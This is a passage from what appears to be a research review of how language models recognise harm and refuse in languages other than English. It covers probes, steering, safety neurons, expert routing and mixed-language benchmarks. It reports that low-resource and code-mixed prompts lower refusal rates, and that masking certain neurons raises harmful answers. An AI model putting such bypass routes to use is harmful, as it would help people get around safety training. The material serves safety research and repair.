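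The evidence of recognition comes from the classifier, which sorts most prompts correctly using only the model's activations. It is less certain which property of the prompts the classifier relies on. The steering by itself is not evidence of recognition, because adding the direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, so a classifier could score well without detecting intent. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this possibility in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them unchanged to prompts written entirely in one of nine other languages.

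In the easy comparison, they used the same kinds of prompts as PolyRefuse. In the hard one, they used XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones in wording. An example of the type is a question about how to kill a computer process. The average AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Languages | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| High-resource | 1.000 | 0.982 |
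| Medium-resource | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Low-resource | 0.989 | 0.713 |

Among the three low-resource languages, probe scores in the hard comparison stayed near 0.79 for Telugu and Swahili but fell to 0.56 for Amharic, barely above guessing. Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, gave nearly the same results. So a probe that sorts obviously different prompts in a language can still do much worse at distinguishing harmful intent from alarming words.

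One passage in the paper confusingly calls the XSTest prompts labelled harmful "safe requests". The counts match the benchmark's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so the researchers presumably compared those two sets.

Poor translation is an alternative explanation for the drop in AUC, but it is unlikely to be the full one. Balani and Panda translated all the prompts with a small translation model, then translated them back and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overlap, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Overlap is only a rough check, however, because when harmful and harmless requests look alike, one mistranslated word can change whether a request is harmful while hardly changing the overlap.

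Tokenisation may also contribute. Qwen's tokeniser used about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the equivalent English. Once the researchers accounted for token counts and translation quality, the link between a language's resource level and the fall in AUC was no longer statistically significant. But Hindi needed about as many tokens as Amharic, and its AUC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences.

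The drop also occurs in English, not only in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda cite a study of English prompts by Dominik Schwarz, in which a difference-of-means probe's AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form. Performance in English may have held up on XSTest partly because the probe tested there had been trained on XSTest in English.

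Balani and Panda conclude that the harm representation degrades in low-resource languages, and that easy comparisons hide this. Their results weaken the claim that the representation is intact, but there is still evidence of some signal, since results for Telugu and Swahili stayed well above chance. They did not measure refusals. The repair may work by detecting dangerous topics, which would be enough for a model to refuse most of PolyRefuse's harmful prompts but would also block harmless questions on the same topics. The repair's low rate of refusals on harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, because those prompts were everyday instructions.

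### Four African languages with little English signal

Oppong and colleagues reach a much more negative conclusion from prompts wholly in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language $\ell$, they measured how much of the English harm direction $r_{\text{en}}$ the language's own harm direction $r_\ell$ contains:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

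If the English direction is (3, 4) and another language's is (2, −1), the retained component is (6 − 4)/25, or 8%. The retained component also equals the gap between the mean harm scores of harmful and safe prompts in that language, divided by the English gap. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average.

For literal translations at layer 16, the retained component was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and in six of them it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Values were similarly low for versions of the harmful prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture.

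The researchers also examined the models' behaviour and found that the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was about 1% across models and languages. That is much lower than the 43.9% refusal rate that Aziz and colleagues reported for low-resource languages, but the two figures measure different things. A fixed list of phrases misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

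For any one combination, the values for the literal and culturally adapted prompts were close, and the directions computed from them had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer from this that the models encode the concepts but do not route them to safety mechanisms. That inference is open to doubt because both directions were computed by subtracting the same set of safe prompts. Any difference between the safe and harmful prompts, including style, would make the two directions look alike.

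Their main example of a model that understood and complied has a similar problem. The text says that Mistral clearly understood a harmful Swahili request, but the note beside the example says that the model failed to understand one version and only partly understood the other.

### How far the results conflict

The studies by Aziz and colleagues and by Oppong and colleagues share two models and two low-resource languages, which makes a partial comparison possible:

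| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Whether harmful prompts outscore harmless ones | Size of the score gap compared with English |
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Layer in Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 16 |
| Layer in Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 16 |
| Low-resource languages | Swahili, Amharic and four others | Swahili, Amharic, Hausa and Twi |
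| Harmless prompts | Translations of one English set | Several public collections, with Hausa and Swahili sharing one |
| Interventions on the model | Yes | No |

The measures differ, but that isn't enough to reconcile the results. In the invented example, the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts was 3. Keeping 10% of it would leave a gap of 0.3 and, with the same spread, an AUC of about 0.60. For a gap that small to give an AUC of 0.85, the spread of the scores would have to be about a quarter of the spread in English. In Qwen, the retained component was slightly negative for both Swahili and Amharic, which normally implies an AUC near or below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues report values far above chance for the same model and languages.

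Depth could explain part of the disagreement in Llama, where the two groups read layers six apart. Ivanova found in a larger Qwen model that signals for different languages align best with English at different depths, so a probe that reads a single layer can miss a language's signal. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups read adjacent layers. Training on English instead of ten languages doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, because Balani and Panda's English-trained probe reached 0.99 for Swahili and 0.98 for Amharic in their easy comparison with that model.

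That leaves the prompts as the most likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language, so the same differences in topic appear in each language and help the direction transfer. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from several public collections, and used a different collection for English than for any of the African languages. Their safe prompts therefore differ from the harmful ones in ways other than harm, and these differences can vary by language and hide a shared harm signal. Some of their test prompts are also barely harmful, such as a question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation.

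The first design probably overstates how well the harm signal transfers, and the second probably understates it. The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest, since Oppong and colleagues also propose that models encode harmful concepts without this leading to refusal. The papers disagree mainly about whether the signal lies along the direction that controls refusal in English. For Gemma, which Oppong and colleagues did not test, the success of the repair is good evidence that it does. In Qwen and Llama, the signal is often readable, but strengthening it frequently fails to produce a refusal. For Amharic, where Qwen and Aya can barely separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, failure to recognise harm remains a serious explanation for the lack of refusals.

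## From recognising harm to writing a refusal in Sarvam-30B

In August 2026, Kompella and Mahajan traced the harm signal through the layers of one model, Sarvam-30B, and into its reply. Their prompts were entirely in English or entirely in one of five Indian languages. The model refuses less reliably outside English, and they conclude that the failure occurs while the model is writing its reply, after it has detected the harm.

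Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so a router sends each token through only a few of its small sub-networks, called experts. Sarvam AI's model card, *Sarvam-30B*, lists 19 layers, 128 experts from which the router picks six per token, and one shared expert. The model uses only 2.4 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token.

According to Sarvam AI's announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, a substantial share of the training budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and the safety training covered risks specific to India as well as standard ones. Languages that are low-resource for most models may therefore not be low-resource for this one.

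### The language fades and returns

Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe to tell which of the six languages a prompt was in. Its accuracy fell and then recovered:

| Layer | Accuracy of the language probe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 11 | 40% |
| 18 | 96% |

Guessing among six equally common languages would be right about 17% of the time, so the language is much harder to identify at layer 11 but can still be detected.

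The harm directions also align at layer 11, where the cosine between the English direction and those of the Indian languages is near 0.90. Oppong and colleagues, studying other models, found cosines close to zero for most of the African languages they tested. Sarvam's training on Indian languages could explain some of the difference, as could the choice of prompts and layers.

However, the harm signal is weaker outside English, even though the directions for different languages can be nearly parallel, as with the refusal directions built from PolyRefuse.

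English words related to safety appear in the logit lens by layer 9, shortly before the language probe reaches its low point. The model could be translating each request into English before judging it, but the lens may also be showing a concept shared across languages as an English word. The language probe can't distinguish these explanations, because the prompt's language would be hard to detect under either one.

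### Recognition at right angles to refusal

The harm direction can be read from Sarvam-30B's activations, and steering along it in the earlier layers also changes whether the model refuses. However, the late-layer change that produces the refusal is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction. This is consistent with the separation between harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in English.

Two perpendicular directions represent different quantities, but the value along one can still affect the value along the other. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for harm and the second for how strongly the model leans towards the words of a refusal. A harmful request produces the activation (5, 0). Because the first number is high, a later layer adds (0, 4), which gives (5, 4). The added part has a cosine of 0 with the harm direction (1, 0), but the layer would not have added it if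 the first number had been low.

It is useful for a model to keep recognising harm separate from refusing. Harmfulness is a property of the request the model has read, while refusal is a choice about what to write next. A model that has to discuss a harmful topic, for example to explain why it is dangerous, needs to recognise the harm without refusing.

The separation also means that a harm score alone can't show whether the model is moving toward a refusal. In the invented example, requests at (5, 0) and (5, 4) have the same harm score, but the model is moving toward a refusal only for the second.

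### Why one push fades

A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. Kompella and Mahajan found that the effect of adding the harm direction in a single pass faded, but adding it at every generated token restored refusal in 65% of cases.

The difference would make sense if the refusal builds up during generation. The added push doesn't carry over directly to the activations of new tokens. It can affect them through attention to the altered token, but they also attend to everything the model has written since. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the effect of a push at the end of the prompt may have to last through hundreds of tokens of text that favours the opposite response. Repeating the push avoids this problem.

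Even a sustained signal was not enough in the remaining 35% of cases. As with any steering experiment, the signal may matter less when the model runs without steering.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) provides independent evidence that refusal forms during generation. Four open reasoning models wrote up to five separate chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

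If whether a model refuses were settled by the end of the prompt, the reasoning chain would make no difference. If instead one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance, the scores for the prompt vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the scores within each chain don't vary at all. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation on average. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the standard deviation with the chain fixed was only 0.003, but that model refused most of the prompts, so there was little variation to remove.

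These results on written reasoning and Kompella and Mahajan's on activations both indicate that the end of the prompt is too early to look for a reasoning model's final decision. Most of the refusal experiments in other languages read or steered chat models that answer immediately, where the first few words of the reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

### A writer and an opposer

Kompella and Mahajan used a gradient method to find which parts of Sarvam-30B produce the refusal. A gradient estimates how much a small change in one component would change the output. They found that the experts produce the refusal and attention counteracts it.

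The residual stream is a sum, so the two contributions simply add up. If $w$ is the direction of the change that writes the refusal, one layer's effect along it is:

$$w \cdot h_{k+1} = w \cdot h_k + \underbrace{w \cdot a_k}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{w \cdot m_k}_{\text{experts}}$$

Suppose the experts contribute +5 towards refusal and attention contributes −3, in the same layer or in different ones. The net contribution is +2. Halving attention's contribution raises the net to +3.5 and leaves the experts' contribution unchanged.

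The most successful repair works roughly this way. Damping the attention component raised refusals with few side effects. Strengthening the experts had side effects too large to be practical, perhaps because the same experts also help write ordinary text. Editing individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, had no effect, even when those heads seemed responsible.

That last result contrasts with *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), which also found attention working against refusal. The researchers trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of a model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads in the deeper layers. Ablating 3% of the heads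 brought the share of harmful answers below 10%.

Removing a few heads may have worked there but not in Sarvam-30B because the opposition in Sarvam is spread over many heads, so that no small group matters much. Another possible explanation, which Yin and colleagues raise as a limit of their own method, is that other parts of a language model can take over the role of a missing component.

Their probe may also have learned to detect harm as much as an intention to refuse, because the refusals in its training data came from a collection of harmful requests and the ordinary answers came from a collection of general conversations. If so, the level stretch shows that the models still recognised the harm while reasoning, which is close to what Kompella and Mahajan describe. It doesn't show that a refusal had already formed.

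### Different experts at the end

Kompella and Mahajan also identified the experts linked to harm in each language and measured how far these groups overlap. The overlap is 0.43 in the middle layers and 0.03 at the end, where 1 would mean identical groups. For comparison, two random groups of ten from 128 experts have an average overlap of about 0.04, calculated as the number of experts in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

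They suggest that this split may cause uneven refusal. During training, a token changes the experts that process it and leaves the others almost unchanged. If most of the refusals in the training data are in English, they mainly train the late experts that handle English. A harmful request in an Indian language could then produce the same signal at layer 11 but pass it to late experts that have been trained much less to turn it into a refusal.

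The argument is plausible, but late layers use different experts for different languages even when harm is not involved. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same ordinary sentences through four models. Routing was most similar across languages in the middle layers and differed more at the start and end, although the pattern was weak in the one model trained mainly for English.

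Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked at what the language-specific experts do in one of those models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified experts that work mostly for a single language and stopped the router from choosing them, then tested the model on mathematics problems in that language:

| Experts blocked | Swahili | Bengali | English |
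|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| Early layers | 6.8% | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Middle layers | 48.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Late layers | 20.4% | 72.4% | 94.4% |

Blocking early experts damaged the model's understanding, and blocking late ones made it drift out of the intended language. Late experts therefore help keep the reply in the right language, which would separate them by language even for harmless prompts. Kompella and Mahajan's explanation could still be correct, since a split that arises from grammar and vocabulary could also stop refusal training from spreading. But an overlap of 0.03 isn't evidence of a split specific to safety. A useful test would be to compare it with the overlap for experts linked to a harmless topic at the same depth.

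The overlap in experts and the language probe's result may be the same finding. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router only multiplies the activation by a matrix, so similar activations must lead to similar experts. By layer 18, when the language becomes readable again, the activations have moved apart, and the choice of experts will tend to diverge too. Wang et al. also found that pairs of prompts could use nearly identical experts while the model was reading and quite different ones once it began to write. For a refusal that builds up during generation, the experts that matter are those the model uses while writing.

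Forcing the late layers to share experts may not fix the problem either. When Bandarkar and colleagues pushed routers in the middle layers towards experts that matter for a task in English, performance in other languages rose by 1–2%. Doing the same in other layers made performance worse.

### How far the account reaches

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer. They found the same arrangement, in which experts write the refusal and attention opposes it, and the gradient method identified it again. The size of the effect of damping attention depended on the model, so the replication supports the description of the mechanism better than it supports damping attention as a general repair.

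The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, especially the 65% figure. Sarvam-30B also reasons in text before it answers, which gives it far more room to build up or lose a refusal than a chat model that replies immediately. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* directs users to the larger Sarvam-105B, which has more layers and a different form of attention. Because attention is the part of Sarvam-30B that opposes refusal, the result may not carry over to the larger model.

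The prompts also did not mix languages. If this account is right, harmful intent in a mixed-language prompt should appear along much the same direction at layer 11, provided that the early layers capture the prompt's meaning. The strength of that signal would probably depend on which languages are mixed. Whether the model then refuses would depend on the late layers, and therefore on which experts process the reply. Nobody has tested either prediction.

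The closest evidence comes from harmless mixed questions, where Park and colleagues found that grammar affects routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cosine similarity between a mixed question's routing and that of its English version was 0.924 when the grammar was English and 0.879 when it was not. Similarity to the version in the other language was 0.912 with English grammar and 0.943 without it. Grammar shifted routing in the same direction in Phi-3.5-MoE, but even questions with English grammar were routed slightly more like the version in the other language (0.905) than the English one (0.896).

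Those figures are averages over all layers, measured while a model reads a question. In Sarvam-30B, the choice that matters for refusal would come while the model writes its reply, which may be in either of a bilingual user's languages or a mixture. The language of the reply could therefore affect refusal more than the grammar of the request does.

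## Neurons, features and layers that languages share for safety

In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions of different languages lined up in the middle layers, and the refusal formed in the late layers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found a similar split in two of three other models, using sparse autoencoder features instead of a single direction. They analyzed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with each request written entirely in one of eight languages: English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian or Hindi.

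The requests came from a collection of potentially harmful questions about technology, which the researchers put through Google Translate. Each model answered them, and three other language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. The researchers then looked for features that predicted the verdict from the last token of the prompt. They ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation $f$ reduces uncertainty about the verdict $y$:

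$$\mathrm{MI}(f, y) = \sum_{f,\,y} p(f, y)\,\log \frac{p(f, y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}$$

The result is 0 if the feature is unrelated to the verdict. The result is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, if half the replies are harmful and the feature is active before exactly those replies. For each language and layer, the researchers kept the five most informative features that were stronger before harmful replies and the five most informative that were stronger before harmless ones. They also picked the five features that best identified the prompt's language.

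These labels describe the model's reply, not the intent of the request. All the requests were potentially harmful, so a "harm feature" here marks a request that the model is about to answer harmfully, which is almost the opposite of a sign that it will refuse. A "harmless" reply could be a refusal, a safe answer or gibberish, because the judges were told to count incoherent text as safe. The features are therefore only indirect evidence about whether the model recognised the harm.

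### Same feature or similar direction

Upadhyaya and Sikdar measure sharing in two ways. The first, Jaccard overlap, counts identical features:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the top five features for Arabic and the top five for Russian have two in common, the lists contain eight different features, and the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

But two different features can push the activation in nearly the same direction. For each feature in one list, the second measure finds the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any in the other list, then averages the results. Two languages with no features in common could still score close to 1.

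The same measures show how far the features that predict harmful replies coincide with those that identify the language:

| Model | Where features best predict the reply | Where languages share them most | Similarity to language features in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly late layers | Middle layers | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Late layers | Late layers | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Late layers | Middle layers | 0.08–0.13 |

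In Llama and Gemma, sharing across languages peaks in earlier layers than the signal about the reply does. Qwen is an exception, although the paper presents this pattern as general. Qwen's late layers had the most sharing in the study, with a similarity of 0.75 between the Indonesian and Vietnamese features for harmless replies.

In Llama and Qwen, features that predict harmful replies also partly encode the language, whereas in Gemma the features for harm and language are largely separate. This difference may come partly from the autoencoders. The researchers trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma. The Gemma autoencoders have a different design and come from the version of the model without chat training.

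The entanglement mattered when the researchers suppressed the five harmful-reply features on Hindi prompts. Harmful replies fell from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. Gemma kept writing Hindi, but Llama and Qwen often drifted into another language, and more than a fifth of their replies were no longer fully fluent. Incoherent replies counted as harmless, so they may account for some of the drop.

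Another test on Qwen replaced Vietnamese features with Chinese ones. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, and the share of harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 15.6%. When the researchers instead chose features unrelated to language, the replies stayed in Vietnamese, and the share of harmful ones fell only to 17.2%.

### Why English looks isolated

English shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models. Its similarity to any other language was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.10 in Gemma. This is surprising because a refusal direction built from English prompts also controls refusal in many other languages.

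The two results may not conflict. Each list includes only five of the 16,000 to 115,000 features in a layer, whereas a refusal direction can combine small contributions from many features. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen were also trained on mostly English text, so they may split English into many specific features and cover other languages with fewer, broader ones. English would then look isolated even if the model's activations were similar across languages.

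### Neurons that appear on several lists

Three other studies from 2026, by overlapping teams, look for individual safety neurons that languages share. Each study lists the safety neurons for each language, using prompts written only in that language, then keeps the neurons that appear on more than one list. The studies define and select neurons differently.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked at the weights of the attention part of each layer. They estimated a neuron's importance by removing it and measuring how much the output changed. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if its importance was in the top 3% for harmful requests with refusals but not for ordinary requests with normal replies. A language's shared set contains the safety neurons it has in common with English.

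Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, using the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. They kept a link if the two neurons tended to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if resetting the first neuron to its usual level on ordinary requests clearly changed the second. They too defined the shared set as the overlap with English.

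In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared feed-forward activations on harmful and safe prompts, so their labels describe the request. For each of six languages, including English, they listed the 5,000 neurons that responded most strongly to harmful prompts. They kept only the neurons on all six lists, about 1,000 in Qwen3-8B and 1,400 in Llama-3.1-8B.

That overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Two random lists of this size would share about 28 neurons, and six random lists would almost certainly share none. But the prompts are translations of one another, so a neuron that responds to a topic common in the harmful set could appear on all six lists without detecting harm.

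To test whether the shared neurons matter, each group masked them by setting their activations either to zero or to typical values from ordinary requests. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers to requests from MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark of harmful requests. The studies averaged over different languages, so their percentages before masking differ.

| Study and model | No masking | Random neurons masked | Shared neurons masked |
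|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 36.5 | 40.7 |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 17.6 | 69.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 24.2 | 71.6 |

Masking the same number of random neurons changed little, so the shared neurons help prevent harmful answers. The experiments can't show whether those neurons help the model recognise harm or write the refusal.

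The effect was smallest for the attention neurons. Across two benchmarks, masking the shared set raised harmful answers by 6 to 12 percentage points, while masking a language's full set of safety neurons raised them by 26 to 37. Much of the full set's effect therefore seems to come from neurons outside the overlap with English. Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but their figures don't support this.

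Miao and colleagues found that masking the shared part in Qwen3 did more harm than masking the full set that contains it (79.0% against 77.4%). Perhaps masking the larger set damaged the text enough to make some harmful answers useless.

### Why the overlap with English can mislead

Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues conclude that safety in other languages depends on a bridge from English. Their method makes some such result likely, because it counts a neuron as shared only if English uses it. Suppose the safety neurons in three languages are:

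- English: 1, 2, 3, 4
- Hindi: 3, 4, 5, 6
- Thai: 4, 5, 6, 7

Hindi shares two neurons with English, and Thai shares one. Hindi and Thai share three with each other, but the method never counts two of those, neurons 5 and 6. Masking the overlap with English could still weaken refusals in both languages, which would make English look like the hub.

The Safety Kernel treats all six languages alike, so a neuron must be on every language's list, including the English one, to qualify. In the example, only neuron 4 would remain. If English were as isolated as Upadhyaya and Sikdar found, dropping it should make the kernel much larger. But when Xie and colleagues left out each language in turn, the kernel never grew by more than 17.6%. The findings may differ because languages share more of the model's reaction to a harmful prompt than of its decision about how to reply. The size of the lists could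 also explain the difference, since lists of 5,000 neurons are much more likely to overlap than lists of five features.

Zhang and colleagues report that languages with more safety neurons are safer, and that other languages have too few. But they also report that 94.2% of the top English neurons for ordinary requests in Qwen3-8B are also top neurons for harmful ones, compared with 90.8% in Bengali. If both lists contain 3% of all neurons, removing the overlap leaves 0.17% of neurons for English and 0.28% for Bengali, which is the opposite of the pattern they describe.

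### What training these neurons adds

All three groups also trained models to refuse while updating only the selected neurons. Harmful answers fell steeply, but each group trained on refusals in several languages, so the data alone could explain much of the gain. Miao and colleagues give a formula that separates the two influences. For a small training step, the change in a language's loss, which is lower when safe replies are more likely, is approximately:

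$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\left(g \cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\lVert g \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for that language on the shared neurons, $g_{\text{en}}$ is the English gradient on the same neurons, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight of the language's own training data. The first term is the benefit from training on English, which is positive only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The second is the effect of training on the language itself, which is never negative.

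If $g$ is (1, 2) and $g_{\text{en}}$ is (2, −1), the first term is 2 − 2 = 0, so English contributes nothing even though both languages use the same two neurons. If $\alpha$ = 1, the second term is 5, so safety still improves. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that overlap alone doesn't guarantee transfer.

The controls show how much the choice of neurons matters. These are the average rates of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail:

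| Neurons trained | Zhang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 31.9% | 26.5% |
| Random, same number | 13.1% | 9.0% | – |
| English safety neurons, same number as the kernel | – | – | 6.8% |
| The study's chosen neurons | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Training randomly chosen neurons achieves more than half of the improvement. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a list of English neurons works nearly as well as an equally long list of neurons that six languages share.

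Training only on English data is a harder test, and the results are inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues trained the English safety neurons on English refusals alone, Llama's rate of harmful answers on a second benchmark fell from 30% to 7%, but Gemma's rose from 8% to 43%. With refusals in several languages, both rates fell below 1%. In a similar comparison by Miao and colleagues, Qwen3 answered 23% of MultiJail requests harmfully after English-only training and 8% after multilingual training.

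The better evidence for transfer comes from tests that leave one language at a time out of the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama, harmful answers in the omitted language fell by more than three-quarters on average. In Miao and colleagues' test on Gemma, the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. A model can therefore learn to refuse in a language without training on refusals in that language. But the remaining data still covered several languages besides English, so the benefit may not have come from English. Neither group reports the same test with random neurons.

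### The layer where meaning outweighs language

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, look for a whole layer that languages share. They give a model the same requests in several languages and group the activations in two ways, by language and by request. For each grouping, they calculate every activation's silhouette score, the measure that Wang and colleagues used for harmful and harmless prompts:

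$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average distance to the rest of the group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. Suppose a Hindi request is on average 2 units from its translations and 5 units from the nearest different request. Its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 when the groups are requests. If it is also on average 5 units from other Hindi requests and 4.5 from requests in the nearest other language, its score is (4.5 − 5)/5 = −0.1 when the groups are languages. The first score is higher because the request's position in this layer depends more on its meaning than on its language.

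The researchers average both scores over all the activations and choose the layer with the largest difference:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \left(S_k^{\text{meaning}} - S_k^{\text{language}}\right)$$

They call this layer the semantic bottleneck. In seven Llama and Qwen models, it lies between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is layer 19 of 28, at the border between what Upadhyaya and Sikdar call middle and late layers. Their finding that languages share features late in Qwen may therefore depend partly on where they set that border.

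Next, Yang and colleagues train a small classifier on the bottleneck layer to separate harmful requests from benign ones, using only English, Chinese and Korean data. If the classifier detects harm, the system inserts an English sentence instructing the model to refuse in the user's language. They also train the model to follow it. Aziz and colleagues' repair also classifies the request first, but then adds a direction instead of a sentence. Both methods bypass the unreliable step between the model's internal harm signal and its refusal.

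The table compares LASA with the best ordinary training method for each model, with scores averaged over two benchmarks. The last column covers the three low-resource languages in the test, none of which were in the training data.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, all ten languages | Harmful answers, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 24.7% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best ordinary method | 4.4% | 12.0% |
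| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 18.8% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best ordinary method | 7.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 4.1% | 10.8% |

Llama gave harmful answers to 8.0% of requests when the classifier read its final layer, a higher rate than with the best ordinary method. Layers closer to the bottleneck gave better results, which is good evidence that the middle layers hold a signal about the request that carries over to other languages.

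The signal may still partly reflect topic, because Yang and colleagues used only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly benign. Balani and Panda's probes did much worse in some low-resource languages when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones. The classifier's accuracy is also limited by how well the model understands the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier was more accurate on Swahili requests when the model scored higher on a general-knowledge test in Swahili, although the gains levelled off.

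Yang and colleagues cite mixed-language prompts as a known weakness of language models but don't test any. The closest test used prompts written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA cut Llama's harmful answers from 29% to 3%. When the match was loose and the model had to infer the meaning, LASA cut the rate from 33% to 11%, while one of the ordinary methods lowered it to 4%.

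An easy way to extend the layer test to mixed text would be to add a Hindi–English version of each request. If that version grouped with its translations at the bottleneck, the classifier would probably work on it too. If it didn't group with them, the problem would lie in the early layers, before the model decides whether to refuse.

### Producing harmful text is a separate ability

A harmful answer requires more than a failure to refuse, because the model must also be able to write it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind that ability. For each weight $w$, they estimated its contribution to harmful replies:

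$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model assigns a low probability to a given harmful reply. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I(w)$, where the score $I(w)$ is the weight times its gradient. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.3 has a score of −0.6, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.6 and makes the harmful reply less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

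Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful output. The reduction held even when the researchers blocked the models from refusing, and the models then often wrote incoherent text. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

Different types of harm share the mechanism. For example, weights found from replies about malware also mattered for hate speech. The pruned models could still detect harmful requests, explain the danger and refuse. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful output, so pruning had not erased most of the underlying knowledge.

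The main experiments compare types of harm, not languages, so they don't show whether the same weights produce harmful text in Hindi and English. But they add another reason to interpret responses to mixed-language requests cautiously, because a model may give no harmful answer only because it can't write a coherent one in that mixture.

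## English prompts with only the harmful phrase translated

A model can fail to refuse a mixed-language request because of the language involved or because of the mixing itself. To separate the two, researchers need the same request in several forms. In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues built such a collection and called it Minionese. They started from 385 harmful English requests and used a language model to write a harmless twin of each one by replacing only the harmful phrases. Human reviewers checked that the twins matched in structure and length. The researchers then reworded all 770 prompts in four ways for each of 18 languages, which gave 55,440 prompts:

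- In a full translation, the whole prompt is in the other language.
- In a mixed prompt, only the phrase that differs between the twins is in the other language.
- In a transliteration, the full translation is in a different script, usually Latin letters.
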